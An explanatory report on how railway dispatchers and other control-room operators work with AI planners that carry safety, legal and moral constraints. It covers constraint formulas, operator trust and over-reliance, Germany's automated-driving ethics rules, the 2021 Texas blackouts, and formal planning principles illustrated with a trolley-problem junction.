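# How human operators rely on AI planning with moral and safety constraints in transport

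## What operators, planners and constraints are

Railways, air traffic and electricity grids all depend on operators, the people in control rooms who watch a network and decide, minute by minute, what may move through it. For decades software has helped them mainly by displaying information and carrying out routine commands. A planner goes further by working out a whole sequence of actions, or a schedule, which it either offers to the operator or puts into effect. The people who set up a planner can give it constraints, which are conditions that limit the plans it may produce. For example, one constraint might keep two trains out of the same stretch of track, and another might stop the planner from favouring one train company over its competitors.

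### A late express and a slow freight train

Suppose an express train is running four minutes late towards a junction. A slow freight train, on time, is approaching the same junction from a branch line, and the two must share one track for several miles after the junction. If the freight train goes first, the express has to follow slowly behind it, but if the express goes first, the freight train has to wait at a red signal and may miss its slot further on.

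The dispatcher decides the order of the trains. The signaller then sets the points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another, and clears the signal. In Britain signallers commonly do both jobs. *DISPLIB* (Kloster, Luteberget and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public library of train dispatching problems, reports that elsewhere a group of dispatchers in a central control room usually still makes these decisions by hand, and that they often make worse decisions when a major disruption puts them under stress.

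Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) watched and interviewed signallers at four locations for its *Class investigation into factors affecting safety-critical human performance in signalling operations* (2020). It found them balancing safe operation, a punctual service and access for track maintenance. While the two trains approach, a maintenance team may phone to ask the signaller to block the line for ten minutes. Signallers grant such requests only when there is a gap between trains, so the order at the junction also affects how long the team waits.

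The decision also affects traffic beyond the junction. Stephens (2024), in *Class I railroads see red over Amtrak’s views on passenger train preference*, reported the freight railway CPKC's view that dispatching is more like a strategy for managing traffic along a whole line than a series of separate red or green lights. CPKC was arguing its own case before a regulator, but the description fits the problem, because holding the freight train helps only if there is somewhere for it to wait.

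Other operators face similar choices with different equipment. An air traffic controller keeps aircraft apart within a sector, a defined volume of airspace, and a supervisor splits or merges sectors as traffic and staffing change. A grid operator watches for power lines about to carry too much current and responds by switching connections, shifting generation or limiting consumption. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, compared these jobs with railway control in a workshop with industry representatives. In all three, operators work with scarce capacity, uncertain forecasts, conflicting aims and little time. On the grid, each remedy works only if it is applied in time, because an overloaded line eventually disconnects automatically.

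The remote assistant of a driverless car has a narrower view than a dispatcher. The car's software drives and alerts the assistant when it cannot resolve a situation, such as a lane closed by roadworks. The assistant typically confirms what is in front of the car or suggests a path, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. The assistant may have to make sense of an unfamiliar street in seconds, without the hours a dispatcher has spent following the whole line.

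### The parts of a planner

A planner needs a description of the problem before it can search for an answer. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard form with a starting state, a set of actions and a goal. Here the starting state is the positions of the two trains, and the goal is for both to have passed. Each action has a precondition that must hold before it and an effect that holds after it. For example, a train can enter the junction only if the junction is free, and once it enters, the junction is occupied. A plan is any sequence of possible actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

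Both orders reach the goal, so the planner also needs an objective, a score for comparing plans. Kloster and colleagues score delay. For a train that begins some step of its journey at time t, when the threshold for lateness is T, the cost is

cost = γ × max(0, t − T) + ζ, with ζ charged only once t reaches T.

Here γ is the penalty for each second of delay, and ζ is a fixed penalty for being late at all. The planner adds up these penalties over all the trains and searches for the plan with the lowest total.

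Suppose the freight train reaches the junction on time at 10:00 and needs ten minutes to clear the shared track. The express was due at 9:58, arrives at 10:02 and needs four minutes. γ is 1 for both trains and ζ is zero. If the freight train goes first, the express enters at 10:10, twelve minutes late, and the total weighted delay is 720 seconds. If the express goes first, it is four minutes late and the freight train is six minutes late, for a total of 600 seconds, so the express goes first. If someone changes only the weight on freight delay, doubling it, the first plan still totals 720 seconds but the second rises to 960, so the freight train goes first.

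The objective ranks plans, while a hard constraint excludes some of them and a soft constraint adds a stated penalty to any plan that breaks it. The central constraint in the DISPLIB model is that when trains share a section of track, the first must leave it, and a set release time must pass, before the next enters. A plan that sends two trains through the same section at 10:02 is infeasible, even if it has an excellent delay score.

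A person can check every possible order for two trains, but a hundred trains have far too many combinations to check. Kloster and colleagues note that even finding a feasible plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Railways that use such software therefore combine exact methods with shortcuts. As a result, the "best plan" an operator receives is often the best one the planner found in the time available.

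Whether a plan needs the operator's approval depends on how the railway has connected the planner to the signals. Some planners produce a recommendation, which the operator may accept or reject. Others act unless somebody stops them. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied British software that uses the timetable to set routes for trains as they arrive. It gives no advance sign of which route it will set, so a signaller who disagrees has to anticipate the choice and set another route first. If the operator is busy on the telephone, a recommendation waits on the screen, whereas the British software sets the route anyway.

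### Safety, law and harm

The constraints on a planner come from different places, and people have different powers to change them.

The most familiar constraints concern physical safety. Railways divide track into block sections, and under normal signalling rules only one train may occupy a section at a time. Braking distances and train length impose further limits. A dispatcher cannot waive any of these constraints to keep trains on time.

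Legal duties concern how the railway treats its users. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1184* (2026) has an article on the impartiality of infrastructure managers, the bodies that run the tracks, in managing capacity and traffic. A recital, which explains the law's purpose, calls for applicants to have access to the network "in an equitable, transparent and non-discriminatory manner". In the United States, by contrast, govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation* gives passenger trains run by or for Amtrak, the national passenger railway, preference over freight at a line, junction or crossing, except in an emergency or where the regulator orders otherwise.

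The preference rule is hard to write into a planner because the meaning of "preference" is disputed. As Stephens reported, Amtrak contends that its trains have absolute priority in every individual dispatching decision. The large freight railways call this unworkable and say it would clog the network. The late express always goes first on Amtrak's reading, but on the freight railways' reading a dispatcher may sometimes send the freight train ahead to keep the line moving. A programmer has to choose one of these readings or get somebody with authority to choose it.

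Moral principles about harm can apply where physics and law leave a choice open. Suppose the air conditioning on the express has failed on a very hot day. Holding the train at a red signal breaks no signalling rule, and a law against discrimination between train companies may not cover it, yet the wait could make passengers ill. Krarup and colleagues define three principles that could govern such a case. Their deontological principle forbids any plan containing an action that is bad in itself. Their utilitarian principle requires a plan to end in one of the best reachable states. Their do-no-harm principle forbids a plan that causes a bad outcome, but not one that merely fails to relieve existing harm.

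These principles can lead to different judgments about the same train, and to apply any of them, someone must first decide which actions and outcomes count as bad. Krarup and colleagues developed them for robots' action plans, but the hot express only illustrates how they would apply to trains.

The categories overlap, since many safety constraints are also legal requirements. The useful distinction is who can change a constraint. A legislature or regulator can change a priority rule but cannot shorten a vehicle's braking distance by decree. The team that installed a planner may decide how it defines harm, without anyone more senior being involved.

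### The interlocking

In rail, the interlocking keeps trains apart, rather than the planner's own safety constraints. It is separate signalling logic that stops anyone from setting conflicting routes. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, in *Impact of Automation*, trace it to mechanical devices of the 1800s and note that modern computer versions perform the same function. In their simulator study, expert signallers worked with three levels of automation, from manual route setting to the software described above, and the interlocking was present at every level. Signalling engineers also work to the principle that equipment should fail to a safe condition, according to *safety strategy chapter 11* from ORR, Britain's rail regulator.

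If the planner has the wrong position for the freight train and tries to send the express onto the track the freight train still occupies, the interlocking blocks the route. The signal stays red and the express waits. A bad recommendation therefore normally causes a delay rather than a collision. This is an inference from how railways arrange the two layers, and nobody has measured it. It holds only while the interlocking is providing the protection.

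Sometimes staff have to work without it. On 14 December 2017 a freight train broke down near Heaton Norris Junction, outside Stockport, and left the signaller unable to clear the signals for two passenger trains. Under growing pressure, the signaller gave both drivers verbal authority to pass red signals. The points were still set from an earlier movement and would take one train across the other's path. One driver noticed and stopped. The other train went through the points at 30 mph and narrowly missed the first.

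In the railway's daily logs for 2014 to 2018, RAIB found 298 incidents involving tasks where the signaller's own decision is the main safeguard, such as letting a farmer drive a tractor over the line or blocking a track for maintenance workers (a line blockage). Many of the incidents involved no near miss, but a planner that recommended when to grant a line blockage would be advising on a decision with little else to catch a mistake.

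Separate protective equipment can also be faulty. RAIB's *Summary of learning* (2023) describes the 1988 collision at Clapham Junction, where a loose wire caused a signal to show proceed when it should have shown red, and 35 people died. In 2017, uncontrolled wiring left over from testing at London Waterloo put a set of points outside the interlocking's protection, and a passenger train hit a stationary engineering train at low speed. These were failures of design, installation and testing, and no AI planner was involved.

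Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways currently apply artificial intelligence only to functions that are not safety-critical. They know the field from inside because they work for Alstom, which makes trains and signalling, but they state this claim as background and did not survey the industry. They give the example of interlocking functions on the Copenhagen Metro that must meet the strictest safety level in the railway standards, which allows one dangerous failure every 100 million to one billion hours, or roughly every 11,000 to 114,000 years.

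They compare this with AI models, which typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy. The two figures measure different things, since not every wrong answer is dangerous, but the gap is very large. A model that made one decision a minute with 99 per cent accuracy would be wrong about once every 100 minutes. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also cite a rule-based expert system for interlocking from 1991, whose reasoning engineers could inspect, so the barrier applies mostly to models that learn from data. It does not apply to a planner that recommends train orders, because such a planner sits above the interlocking.

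### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's attitude towards the planner, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the planner's output or leaving it to act. In *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of psychological research, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) treat trust as a state that influences behaviour. Trust does not fully determine reliance, however. In laboratory studies reviewed by Balfe and colleagues, people running a simulated pasteurisation plant turned to automation they knew to be unreliable when faults made the plant too hard to manage by hand. A dispatcher busy with six other trains might likewise accept a plan without much faith in it.

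A dispatcher who reads "express first" and sends the freight train first rejects the recommendation by choosing another permitted action. An override forces an action that a constraint forbids, or switches the constraint off. Everyday railway language blurs this distinction. RAIB, for instance, writes of signallers overriding route-setting software when they take over from it, even though the route they set may be permissible.

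Over-reliance means accepting the planner's output when it is wrong. If the freight train's engine is failing and the planner has no record of it, a dispatcher who accepts its plan to send the freight train first may end up with a broken-down train on the shared track. Under-reliance means rejecting the output when it is right. In the example with equal weights, refusing to send the express first would add two minutes to the total delay.

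Constraints make it harder to judge whether a plan is right. A planner that must avoid harm to passengers will sometimes recommend a slower plan to do so. An operator who judges that plan only by its delay will think it is a mistake and reject it.

Automation bias is a habit that leads to over-reliance. Li and colleagues describe it as relying on a system's recommendations instead of carefully searching for and weighing information, even to the point of ignoring evidence against them. Over-reliance can also occur without automation bias. For example, a dispatcher may check all the available information, find no sign of engine trouble and still accept a bad plan. Training against automation bias would not have helped in that case, but a message from the train driver would have.

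The aim is for a person's trust to match what the automation can actually do, not to be as high as possible. Balfe and colleagues call this match calibration, and they stress that the automation's competence may change with circumstances. Route-setting software can run every timetabled train on an ordinary day and still choose badly when its timetable data are wrong. A signaller who trusts it equally in both situations will either miss errors when the data are wrong or do needless work on the ordinary day. Balfe and colleagues observed experienced signallers at work in four British signalling centres and questioned them about trust. Understanding what the automation was doing emerged as the strongest factor in these signallers' trust, whereas laboratory studies had consistently put the automation's reliability and competence first.

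Such evidence is scarce. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, closely analysed 25 recent papers and found only two about railways, against four each for electric power and nuclear plants. They concluded that rail is underrepresented for such a complex industry. There is probably more research on older railway automation than this count suggests, because their search terms included "artificial intelligence" and the 25 papers do not include the study of trust among British signallers. Across all industries, users helped assess the system in only 11 of the 25 papers.

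## Choosing which constraints the planner must obey

Someone has to choose a planner's constraints before a programmer can write them. It helps to consider the people a plan could hurt before consulting the rulebook. A team that starts with the rulebook will find the block sections and braking distances, but it may overlook the passengers on an express train with broken air conditioning.

### From people to constraints

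The work can go in five steps.

1. List everyone whom a plan could harm or treat unfairly, including people who never buy a ticket, such as track workers.
2. Find the rule or reason that protects each of them, and write down its purpose as well as its wording.
3. Sort each protection into a class. "Never" means a hard constraint. "Only for a stated reason" means a hard constraint with a short list of exceptions, and a record of which exception applied. "Trade off" means a soft constraint or a term in the objective.
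4. Name the person or body that decides the class and the wording.
5. Check that the planner will receive the data it needs to apply the constraint, and in time.

For the late express and the slow freight train, part of the result might look like this.

| Who is at risk | What protects them | Class | Who decides | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance team on the track | Safety rules for line blockages | Never send a train into the blocked section | Infrastructure manager, under the safety regulator | Limits and times of each blockage |
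| Passengers on the hot express | The duty not to make people ill | Hold for over ten minutes only if the line ahead is blocked or unsafe | Infrastructure manager, after consulting the train companies | State of the air conditioning, temperature, number aboard |
| Passengers on other trains | Punctuality targets | Trade off minutes of delay | Infrastructure manager | Train positions and timetable |

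The ten-minute limit is only an example, and a real team would need medical advice to set one. Fairness between train companies should also be a constraint, but it raises its own problems.

Deciding which constraints the planner must never break is the difficult step, because a planner with too many hard constraints may find no permitted plan. Suppose both trains at the junction have lost their air conditioning and one must wait a quarter of an hour. If the planner may never hold a hot train, it has no plan to offer the dispatcher when help would be most useful.

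This procedure is supported by argument rather than by trials with dispatchers or signallers. The best evidence on how informed people sort such reasons comes from road transport.

### Eighteen experts and a cyclist

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 of the 35 automated vehicle experts they approached. Twelve worked in universities and six in industry, in fields such as motion planning, ethics, law and human factors. They were researchers, consultants and engineers, and none supervised traffic for a living. Each answered a questionnaire during an online interview while the researcher mostly listened. The first questions were about what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre and which moral aspects matter.

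The researchers coded the answers separately, settled disagreements by discussion and arrived at thirteen categories of reasons. Six concern how the car deals with other people: obeying traffic law, behaving in ways others accept as legitimate, adapting to local customs, treating people fairly, minimising risk and communicating with others on the road. Four more are efficiency, comfort, acceptance by users and the public, and care for the environment. The last three concern control of the vehicle: watching the road continuously, warning a driver in good time before handing over, and not relying on that driver to stay alert.

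In these opening answers, five of the thirteen categories each came from a single expert. The list is therefore more useful for checking that a team has forgotten nobody than for measuring how widely people hold each reason. Suryana and colleagues also linked the reasons to the people behind them, such as lawmakers, designers, passengers and other road users, which can help a team start deciding whom to consult.

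The experts then watched a video in which an automated car is taking a passenger to an important meeting. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight.

The interviewers asked experts to predict what would happen next, not to judge what should happen. Some expected the car to stay behind the cyclist, because manufacturers program cars to obey the law. Five expected the human driver to take over and pass. If they are right, a constraint that seems pointless can lead people to override it, though nobody observed a driver doing this.

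Several experts also volunteered an opinion on what the car should do. Only the specialist in law said it should stay behind the cyclist. At least six said it should pass, because a car sitting close behind a cyclist causes stress, holds up traffic and may create new risks as the drivers behind grow frustrated. On this view, obeying the yellow lines can make the road less safe, even though the lines are there for safety.

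The rule defeats its purpose only if the car can see that passing is safe and if following at a distance is no better. Highway authorities often paint such lines where drivers cannot see far enough ahead, and an opposite lane that is empty now may not be in five seconds. The car could also ease the cyclist's stress by dropping back.

Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the interviews, and these fit the classes above quite well. Safety always comes first. Obeying the law is the default, with narrow exceptions where it conflicts with something more important. Comfort, efficiency and environmental quality can justify a pragmatic choice if safety is fully maintained. But only a legislature or regulator, not a manufacturer or a panel of experts, could move a traffic law out of the "never" class.

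### A supervisor that prompts a new plan

Much the same team, at Delft University of Technology, has proposed a way for the car to detect such conflicts as it drives. In *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) added a software supervisor to a car's planner. At each time step, the supervisor scores how well the car's behaviour serves a policymaker who wants cars to keep to their lane, a cyclist who wants safety and comfort, and a driver who wants to arrive quickly. Scores range from 0 to 1, where 1 is full satisfaction. If any score falls below 0.7, the planner searches for a new path and may reduce the penalty for entering the forbidden lane.

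The driver's score, for example, stays at 1 until the car has spent ten seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. After that, if t is the number of seconds spent that close,

driver's score = e^(−0.2 × (t − 10)),

which drops below 0.7 after about twelve seconds.

The test was a single simulated encounter. Without the supervisor, the car trailed the cyclist, speeding up and slowing down, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With the supervisor, the driver's falling score triggered a new search at 11.5 seconds. The car then moved into the other lane, passed the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor flags a conflict without resolving it, and that its thresholds do not capture how a human driver judges oncoming traffic or visibility in hilly areas.

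The chosen numbers have some odd consequences. The policymaker's score is e^(−0.2 × d) for a car d metres over the centre line. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, a car driving down the middle of the oncoming lane is 1.75 metres over and still scores 0.705, so its breach of the lane rule would not prompt a new search. A car that follows the cyclist at 13 metres gets full marks from all three parties however long it follows, although its passenger is just as late. A team that sets thresholds like these should work out what they forbid before relying on them.

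*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) compared four paths in a follow-up simulation: passing with a small, medium or large gap, and staying behind. With equal weight on the three parties, the closest pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change which path scored highest. The researchers stress that their method does not endorse breaking traffic rules.

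The result is still uncomfortable because the winning path left the cyclist the least room. In a weighted total, time saved for the driver can offset reduced safety for the cyclist. A minimum passing distance, set as a hard constraint, could have ruled out that path before scoring began.

### Fixed rules, context or total harm

People who reject this sort of weighing have good reasons to prefer fixed rules. Others on the road can predict what a rule-following car will do, and several of the 18 experts valued obedience to traffic law partly for that reason. An inspector can check from a log whether the car crossed the line, whereas checking a weighted score means arguing about the weights. Unlike a driver who makes a single exception, a planner that bends a rule will do so at every junction where the same conditions recur. Fixed rules should also suit signallers, since the British signallers'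 trust depended heavily on understanding their route-setting software.

The case for weighing reasons in context is that rule writers cannot foresee every situation. One expert said that a car stuck behind a cyclist beside an empty lane would look "stupid" to human drivers. Even a sensible rule, such as damaging property to spare people, can go wrong. BMVI's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the report of an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry, gives the examples of an oil spill from a road tanker and the collapse of a city's power grid. The commission still adopted the rule, as the workable option that would prevent the most harm in most cases. On the railway, a rule that always sends the hot express ahead could deliver it to a closed station where nobody can get off.

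Minimising total expected harm is attractive because it counts everyone, including people no rule mentions. The commission's report contains a strong argument for it. Suppose programmers set every car to injure as few people as possible. Nobody knows before an accident who the victims will be, so if the setting lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including the people it later fails to save. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people nobody can identify beforehand.

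The argument holds only if the risk falls equally on everyone, and on a railway it often does not. A plan that saves thousands of passengers a minute each by shortening a maintenance team's time on the track puts all the added danger on the team.

A planner can use different approaches for different constraints. Where a life depends on a rule, as with a line blockage, predictability is worth an occasional absurd delay. Minutes of delay are easy to add up and trade off against each other. People will disagree most about cases like the hot express, where a rule needs exceptions and somebody has to specify them in advance.

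### Germany's official choice

When the German government had to choose constraints, it turned to a commission that first met in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. In June 2017 the commission published 20 rules, which it reached by deliberation, without testing anything on drivers.

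In an unavoidable accident, the commission's rules prohibit software from distinguishing between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition, and from offsetting victims against one another. Those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating it. Human life comes before animals and property. However, the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

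The commission also declined to prescribe how a car should choose between one life and another, because it concluded that such a choice depends too much on the situation for anyone to program an answer that is beyond ethical question. It said designers should instead prevent these situations, for example by restricting where the cars may drive. The members could not fully agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them. BMVI records the disagreement and recommends further study. A railway team could also record its unresolved cases and study them further, so that a programmer does not settle them by accident.

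The German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules on 23 August 2017, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a notice from the law firm Bird & Bird. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving required accident-avoidance systems to give human life the highest priority and not to weigh lives by personal characteristics. A European Commission expert group issued recommendations in 2020, but its advice on crash dilemmas is little help with routine cases like the cyclist.

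### Missing data in the Texas blackouts

A well-chosen constraint can still fail because nobody has recorded whom it protects. This happened in Texas in February 2021, when human operators were applying such a constraint on the electricity grid.

Extreme cold had shut down power stations across Texas. ERCOT, the organisation that runs most of the state's grid, ordered local utilities to cut off customers to keep the grid from collapsing. At the peak, the cuts reached 20,000 megawatts of demand. The utilities chose which circuits to disconnect, and their plans spared "critical loads" such as hospitals, police stations and water works. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died during the storm.

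*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official investigation by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the grid reliability body (NERC), found that most of the gas production and processing sites it surveyed were not on the protected lists. Disconnections therefore contributed to power cuts at sites that supplied fuel to power stations, when the grid was already short of power.

The gap arose because a site gained protection only if it notified its utility, and ERCOT had no other way of knowing about it. The state's application form said it did not apply to "field services", which may have discouraged gas producers from applying. Some utilities in the neighbouring grid region to the north had already included gas sites in their plans.

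The missing entries made the crisis worse but did not start it. Loss of power accounted for 23.5 per cent of the fall in gas production, but that figure includes power lost when weather brought down lines. FERC and NERC could not determine what share was due to deliberate disconnection. Of the gas-fired generating units that had fuel problems, 60 per cent had failed or cut their output before the first customer was disconnected.

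Texas corrected the form in March 2021. A state law in June required officials to map the electricity supply chain, update the map every year and write rules for designating critical gas sites. Only sites prepared to run in a weather emergency can qualify. This condition matters because each protected site leaves fewer circuits to share the power cuts. Utilities also had to reserve at least a quarter of demand for automatic emergency disconnection, and with so many circuits excluded, they struggled to rotate the cuts.

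In Texas, a site that was missing from the list had no protection. A railway could repeat this mistake with the hot express. If the driver's report of the failed air conditioning gets no further than the train company's maintenance desk, the planner will treat the express like any other train and may hold it at the red signal. The railway could instead have the planner flag, by default, any train whose air conditioning status is unknown on a very hot day, so that the dispatcher checks with the driver before holding it.

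## Writing moral principles into a planner

Once a railway has decided that its planner must not make passengers ill, a programmer has to express that decision in a form the planner can use in its search. Researchers have proposed several designs for this, which give different guarantees but all depend on someone labelling actions or outcomes as good or bad.

The evidence is mostly proofs, worked examples and simulations. Seven planning and robotics experts tried one design, and lay people answered an online questionnaire about the explanations another design produced. No dispatcher or signaller took part in either study.

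### Hard and soft constraints as formulas

Let π be a plan and D(π) its total weighted delay. A planner with both kinds of constraint looks for the plan that minimises

D(π) + w₁ × v₁(π) + w₂ × v₂(π) + …

among the plans that satisfy every hard constraint. Each v measures how badly the plan breaks one soft constraint (in the simplest case, 1 if it breaks the constraint and 0 if it does not). Each w is the price of breaking it.

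A hard constraint works like a soft one with an infinite penalty. *Bounded Morality* (2026), which treats moral reasoning as computation, writes moral rules this way. A course of action that satisfies the rules keeps its ordinary value, and any other gets a value of minus infinity. The planner can therefore stop exploring a course of action as soon as it breaks a rule, which can save a lot of computation.

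In the example of the late express and the slow freight train, the choice between a penalty and a hard constraint can decide which train goes first. With freight delay weighted double, the freight-first plan won with the lower score, 720 against 960. If the express had lost its air conditioning, the team might add a rule against holding a hot train for more than five minutes. The freight-first plan would break that rule by holding the express for eight. With a penalty of 200, the plan would score 920 and still win. With a penalty of 300, it would score 1,020, and the express would go first. A team that chose 200 might believe it had protected the passengers, but the penalty would have changed nothing at this junction. A hard constraint would exclude the freight-first plan whatever the delay.

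### Six people at a junction

Krarup and colleagues restrict a planning model so that every plan it produces satisfies a chosen moral principle. They build on *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019), whose journal version appeared in 2020.

Krarup and colleagues describe the starting state, the actions and the goal with true-or-false variables. A fact is a variable or its negation. They add a utility function, u, which gives a number to every action and every fact. Negative numbers mean morally bad, positive numbers mean good, and zero means neutral. (One formula in the paper reverses the sign for "bad", so a programmer who copied it would forbid the good outcomes.) The value of a final state is the sum of the utilities of all the facts in it.

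Their example is a railway version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment from moral philosophy. A train is approaching a junction. Five people are stuck on the track ahead and one person is on the other track. The operator can pull a lever to divert the train, or refrain. The model looks like this:

- **Variables:** "5 will die", "1 will die" and "done", which records that the operator has chosen.
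- **Start:** "5 will die" is true and the other two are false.
- **Goal:** "done" is true.
- **Pull:** makes "5 will die" false, "1 will die" true and "done" true.
- **Refrain:** makes "done" true and changes nothing else.
- **Utilities:** −5 if the five will die and +5 if they will not; −1 if the one will die and +1 if not. Everything else, including both actions, is 0.

The two final states are then worth

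refrain: −5 + 1 + 0 = −4

pull: +5 − 1 + 0 = +4.

The three principles give three different verdicts.

| Principle | Refrain (−4) | Pull (+4) | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological: no inherently bad action | Permitted | Permitted | Both actions have a utility of zero |
| Utilitarian: a best reachable final state | Forbidden | Permitted | No reachable state is worth more than +4 |
| Do-no-harm: no bad outcome caused by the plan | Permitted | Forbidden | Pulling causes one death; refraining causes none of the five |

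The deontological principle permits pulling, even though it kills someone, because the principle considers only the action's label, and "pull" is labelled neutral here. If "pull" were labelled −1, the principle would permit only refraining. In another version of the problem, the only way to save five people is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Lindner and colleagues label "push" as −1, so the principle forbids it. The formalism does not require an action's label to agree with its effects, so an action can count as neutral even if all its effects are bad. Lindner and colleagues leave it to the modeller to enforce consistency where it is wanted.

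The utilitarian verdict depends just as heavily on the values the modeller assigns. If the modeller had valued the one person's life at 6 instead of 1, refraining would be worth +1 and pulling the lever −1, so the planner would refrain.

### Building each principle into the model

The deontological principle is the easiest to build in. The programmer deletes all actions with negative utility from the model, so the planner cannot use them. None of the actions at the junction has negative utility, so the programmer deletes nothing there.

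For the do-no-harm principle, the programmer gives each bad fact a marker, initially off, that records whether the plan produced it. Any action that makes the fact true turns its marker on, and any action that makes the fact false turns it off. The programmer also adds a condition to the goal that, at the end, each bad fact must be false or its marker must be off. If the operator refrains, "5 will die" is still true but its marker is off, so the plan passes. If the operator pulls the lever, "1 will die" is true and its marker is on, so the plan fails. Ordinary planning software can handle this without modification because pulling the lever is now just a plan that does not reach the goal.

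The utilitarian principle takes much more work. The program lists every combination of the variables, ranks them by total utility and has the planner try to reach the best one. If the planner cannot, the program tries the next. At the junction, three variables give eight combinations. The top two are worth +6 because nobody dies in them, but no action leads to either. Pulling the lever reaches the third, which is worth +4 and meets the goal, so the search stops there.

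With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so thirty variables give more than a billion. A model of ten trains and ten track sections, with one variable for each pairing of train and section, has 100 variables and about 10³⁰ combinations. Trying each combination means solving a separate planning problem. A programmer could shorten the list by ranking only the variables that carry some moral value (two of the three at the junction), but it would still double with each such variable added.

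Krarup and colleagues state two guarantees for these restrictions. Every plan from the restricted model solves the original problem and satisfies the principle. If the restricted model has no plan, the original problem has no permissible plan. Both guarantees apply only to the model, so if it has the wrong position for a train or the wrong label for an action, the planner can produce a harmful plan that still satisfies the principle.

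Checking a finished plan is also easier under some principles than others. Lindner and colleagues prove that a deontological check takes one pass through the plan's actions. A utilitarian check is as hard as planning in the worst case, because the checker must confirm that no reachable state is better. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) lists computational simplicity as a strength of moral rules, but stresses that following them assumes a lot, including perfect knowledge of every state that could arise. A railway's rules may take years to write even if they are quick to check.

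### What counts as causing harm

Under the markers' simple test, a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan has it as an effect. Lindner and colleagues had used a more thorough test. They check, for every possible selection of the plan's actions, whether the harm would still have happened if the operator had skipped them. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million such selections. The markers avoid that work, but they are cruder. If passengers on the hot express are already ill when the plan begins, and one of the plan's actions lists "passengers ill" among its effects, the marker turns on and the planner rejects the plan, even though skipping that action would not have helped anyone.

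Both tests check only the final state, so they miss harm that ends before the plan does. A plan that holds the train in the sun for an hour passes both tests if "carriage dangerously hot" becomes false once the express reaches a station. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding facts that become true when harm occurs and then stay true. On the railway, such a fact might be "passengers have been in dangerous heat".

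A harder problem is deciding whether holding a train is an action. One modeller might write an action called "hold the express" with "passengers ill" as an effect, and the do-no-harm principle would then forbid it. Another might model the same red signal with only an action for clearing it, so that the train waits if nobody clears the signal. No action then causes the illness, so the principle allows the planner to hold the train indefinitely. Signallers would probably say that they were holding the train, so the first model seems better for a railway, but the formal principle does not require it.

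Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter principle, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may neither harm people nor let them come to harm. It forbids any plan whose final state includes harm that another plan would have avoided. This closes the gap for the hot express, but it can leave the planner with no permissible plan.

### When no plan is permitted

The Asimovian principle permits no plan in the trolley problem, because either choice leads to deaths that the other would have avoided. One person dies if the lever is pulled, and five die if it is not.

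A true moral dilemma is a situation in which every option is wrong. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) notes that theories which judge actions by their consequences normally do not allow such dilemmas. But a utilitarian planner that follows the procedure Krarup and colleagues describe can still fail to offer a plan, because it returns "impermissible" whenever the best reachable state does not meet the goal. For example, if the best outcome for everyone's health were to keep the hot express in a station with its doors open, but the goal required it to pass the junction, the dispatcher would get no plan because somebody had written the goal too rigidly.

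A planner should also return empty results more often as it considers more people and looks further ahead. *Bounded Morality* points out that this typically shrinks the set of permitted actions, because the planner has to satisfy more constraints for longer.

When the planner returns no plan, the operator needs to know why. The planner may have run out of time, in which case it might help to let the search continue. Or it may have shown that no plan exists, in which case somebody has to relax a constraint or change the goal. The screen should show a different message for each case.

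Krarup and colleagues have a fallback, although they designed it for explaining plans. When the planner follows the do-no-harm principle, an operator might ask why it did not pull the lever. No permitted plan includes pulling it, so the software drops the principle, solves the problem again, and presents the resulting plan with an explanation that it is impermissible because it causes one person's death. A control room could use the same method when it has no permitted plan, provided that the screen never presents the impermissible plan as an ordinary recommendation.

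Take the case where both trains at the junction have lost their air conditioning and one must wait a quarter of an hour, against a limit of ten minutes. The dispatcher might receive something like this:

- No plan keeps both trains within the ten-minute limit. The search is complete.
- Option A holds the first train for 15 minutes, with 400 people aboard.
- Option B holds the second train for 15 minutes, with 90 people aboard.
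- Until you choose, both trains stay at red. After 10:12, both will exceed the limit.

The last line matters because doing nothing is not a safe default here. A red signal protects the trains from a collision, but the carriages keep getting hotter. This layout is a suggestion based on the argument above and would need testing with dispatchers.

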